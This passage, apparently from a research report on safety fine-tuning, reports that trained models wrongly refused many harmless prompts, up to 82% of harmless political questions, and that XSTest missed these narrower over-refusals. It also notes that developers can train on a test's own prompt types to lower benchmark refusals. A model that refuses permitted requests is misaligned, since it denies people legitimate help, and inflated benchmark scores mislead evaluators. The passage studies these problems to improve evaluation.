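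Their basic method follows ThinkSafe, in which the model writes its own refusals. On 1,539 new pairs of matched harmful and harmless prompts, the trained Qwen3-8B refused 91.9% of the harmful prompts but also 32.9% of the harmless ones. Adding about 5,000 harmless prompts from similar pairs to the training data, with the model's own answers, cut wrong refusals to 4.2% but also lowered correct refusals to 87.7%.

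Using the model's own answers also reduced wrongful refusals in another experiment. When the researchers mixed in harmless prompts with SafeChain's answers, the model refused 15.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. When they replaced those answers with the model's own, and checked that none were refusals, it refused only 5.2%, though it gave slightly more unsafe answers.

### Whether XSTest detects these errors

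XSTest caught the extreme case, the model that refused 74% of its safe prompts. It missed the narrower errors almost completely. López-Ávila and colleagues trained two models with and without the harmless halves of the pairs, and measured the percentage of harmless prompts that each refused:

| Model | Harmless halves in training | Political prompts refused | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
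| Qwen3-8B | No | 53.0 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | No | 82.0 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Yes | 28.7 | 19.2 |

The Qwen3 model went from refusing about 816 of the 1,539 harmless political prompts to 71, and its XSTest score didn't change.

XSTest was built to test for a different mistake, and most of its safe prompts check whether a model misreads an alarming word or topic. A model could pass them all and still refuse to discuss an election. The safe prompts are single-sentence questions, 25 of each of ten types, and an average over the types can hide a high refusal rate on one of them. In the original study, GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the safe prompts, but 52% of those asking for private details of fictional characters.

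Developers can also train models on the same types of prompts that a test uses. López-Ávila and colleagues wrote nearly 12,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous, in 18 categories that include all ten of XSTest's types. Training on them reduced refusals on XSTest, but some of that improvement may not carry over to other harmless requests.

SInternal's good scores on XSTest therefore show that its models don't generally refuse requests just because they sound alarming, but not whether the models can tell a factual question from a request for propaganda, or a safe level of detail from a dangerous one.

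In principle, verification training suits this problem, because a developer can write the boundary into the safety specification. But SInternal's current training data would need to include factual political questions, with full answers that Claude had judged safe. Many of the safe answers in its training pairs are presumably refusals, so if all the political prompts were requests for propaganda, the model could learn that refusing is the safe response to politics.

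The judge would have to apply the same boundary. Llama-Guard's elections category covers only false information about how elections work, so Llama-Guard could rate propaganda as safe. A developer who used it to reward or test the civics tutor would enforce Meta's rules instead of the school's.
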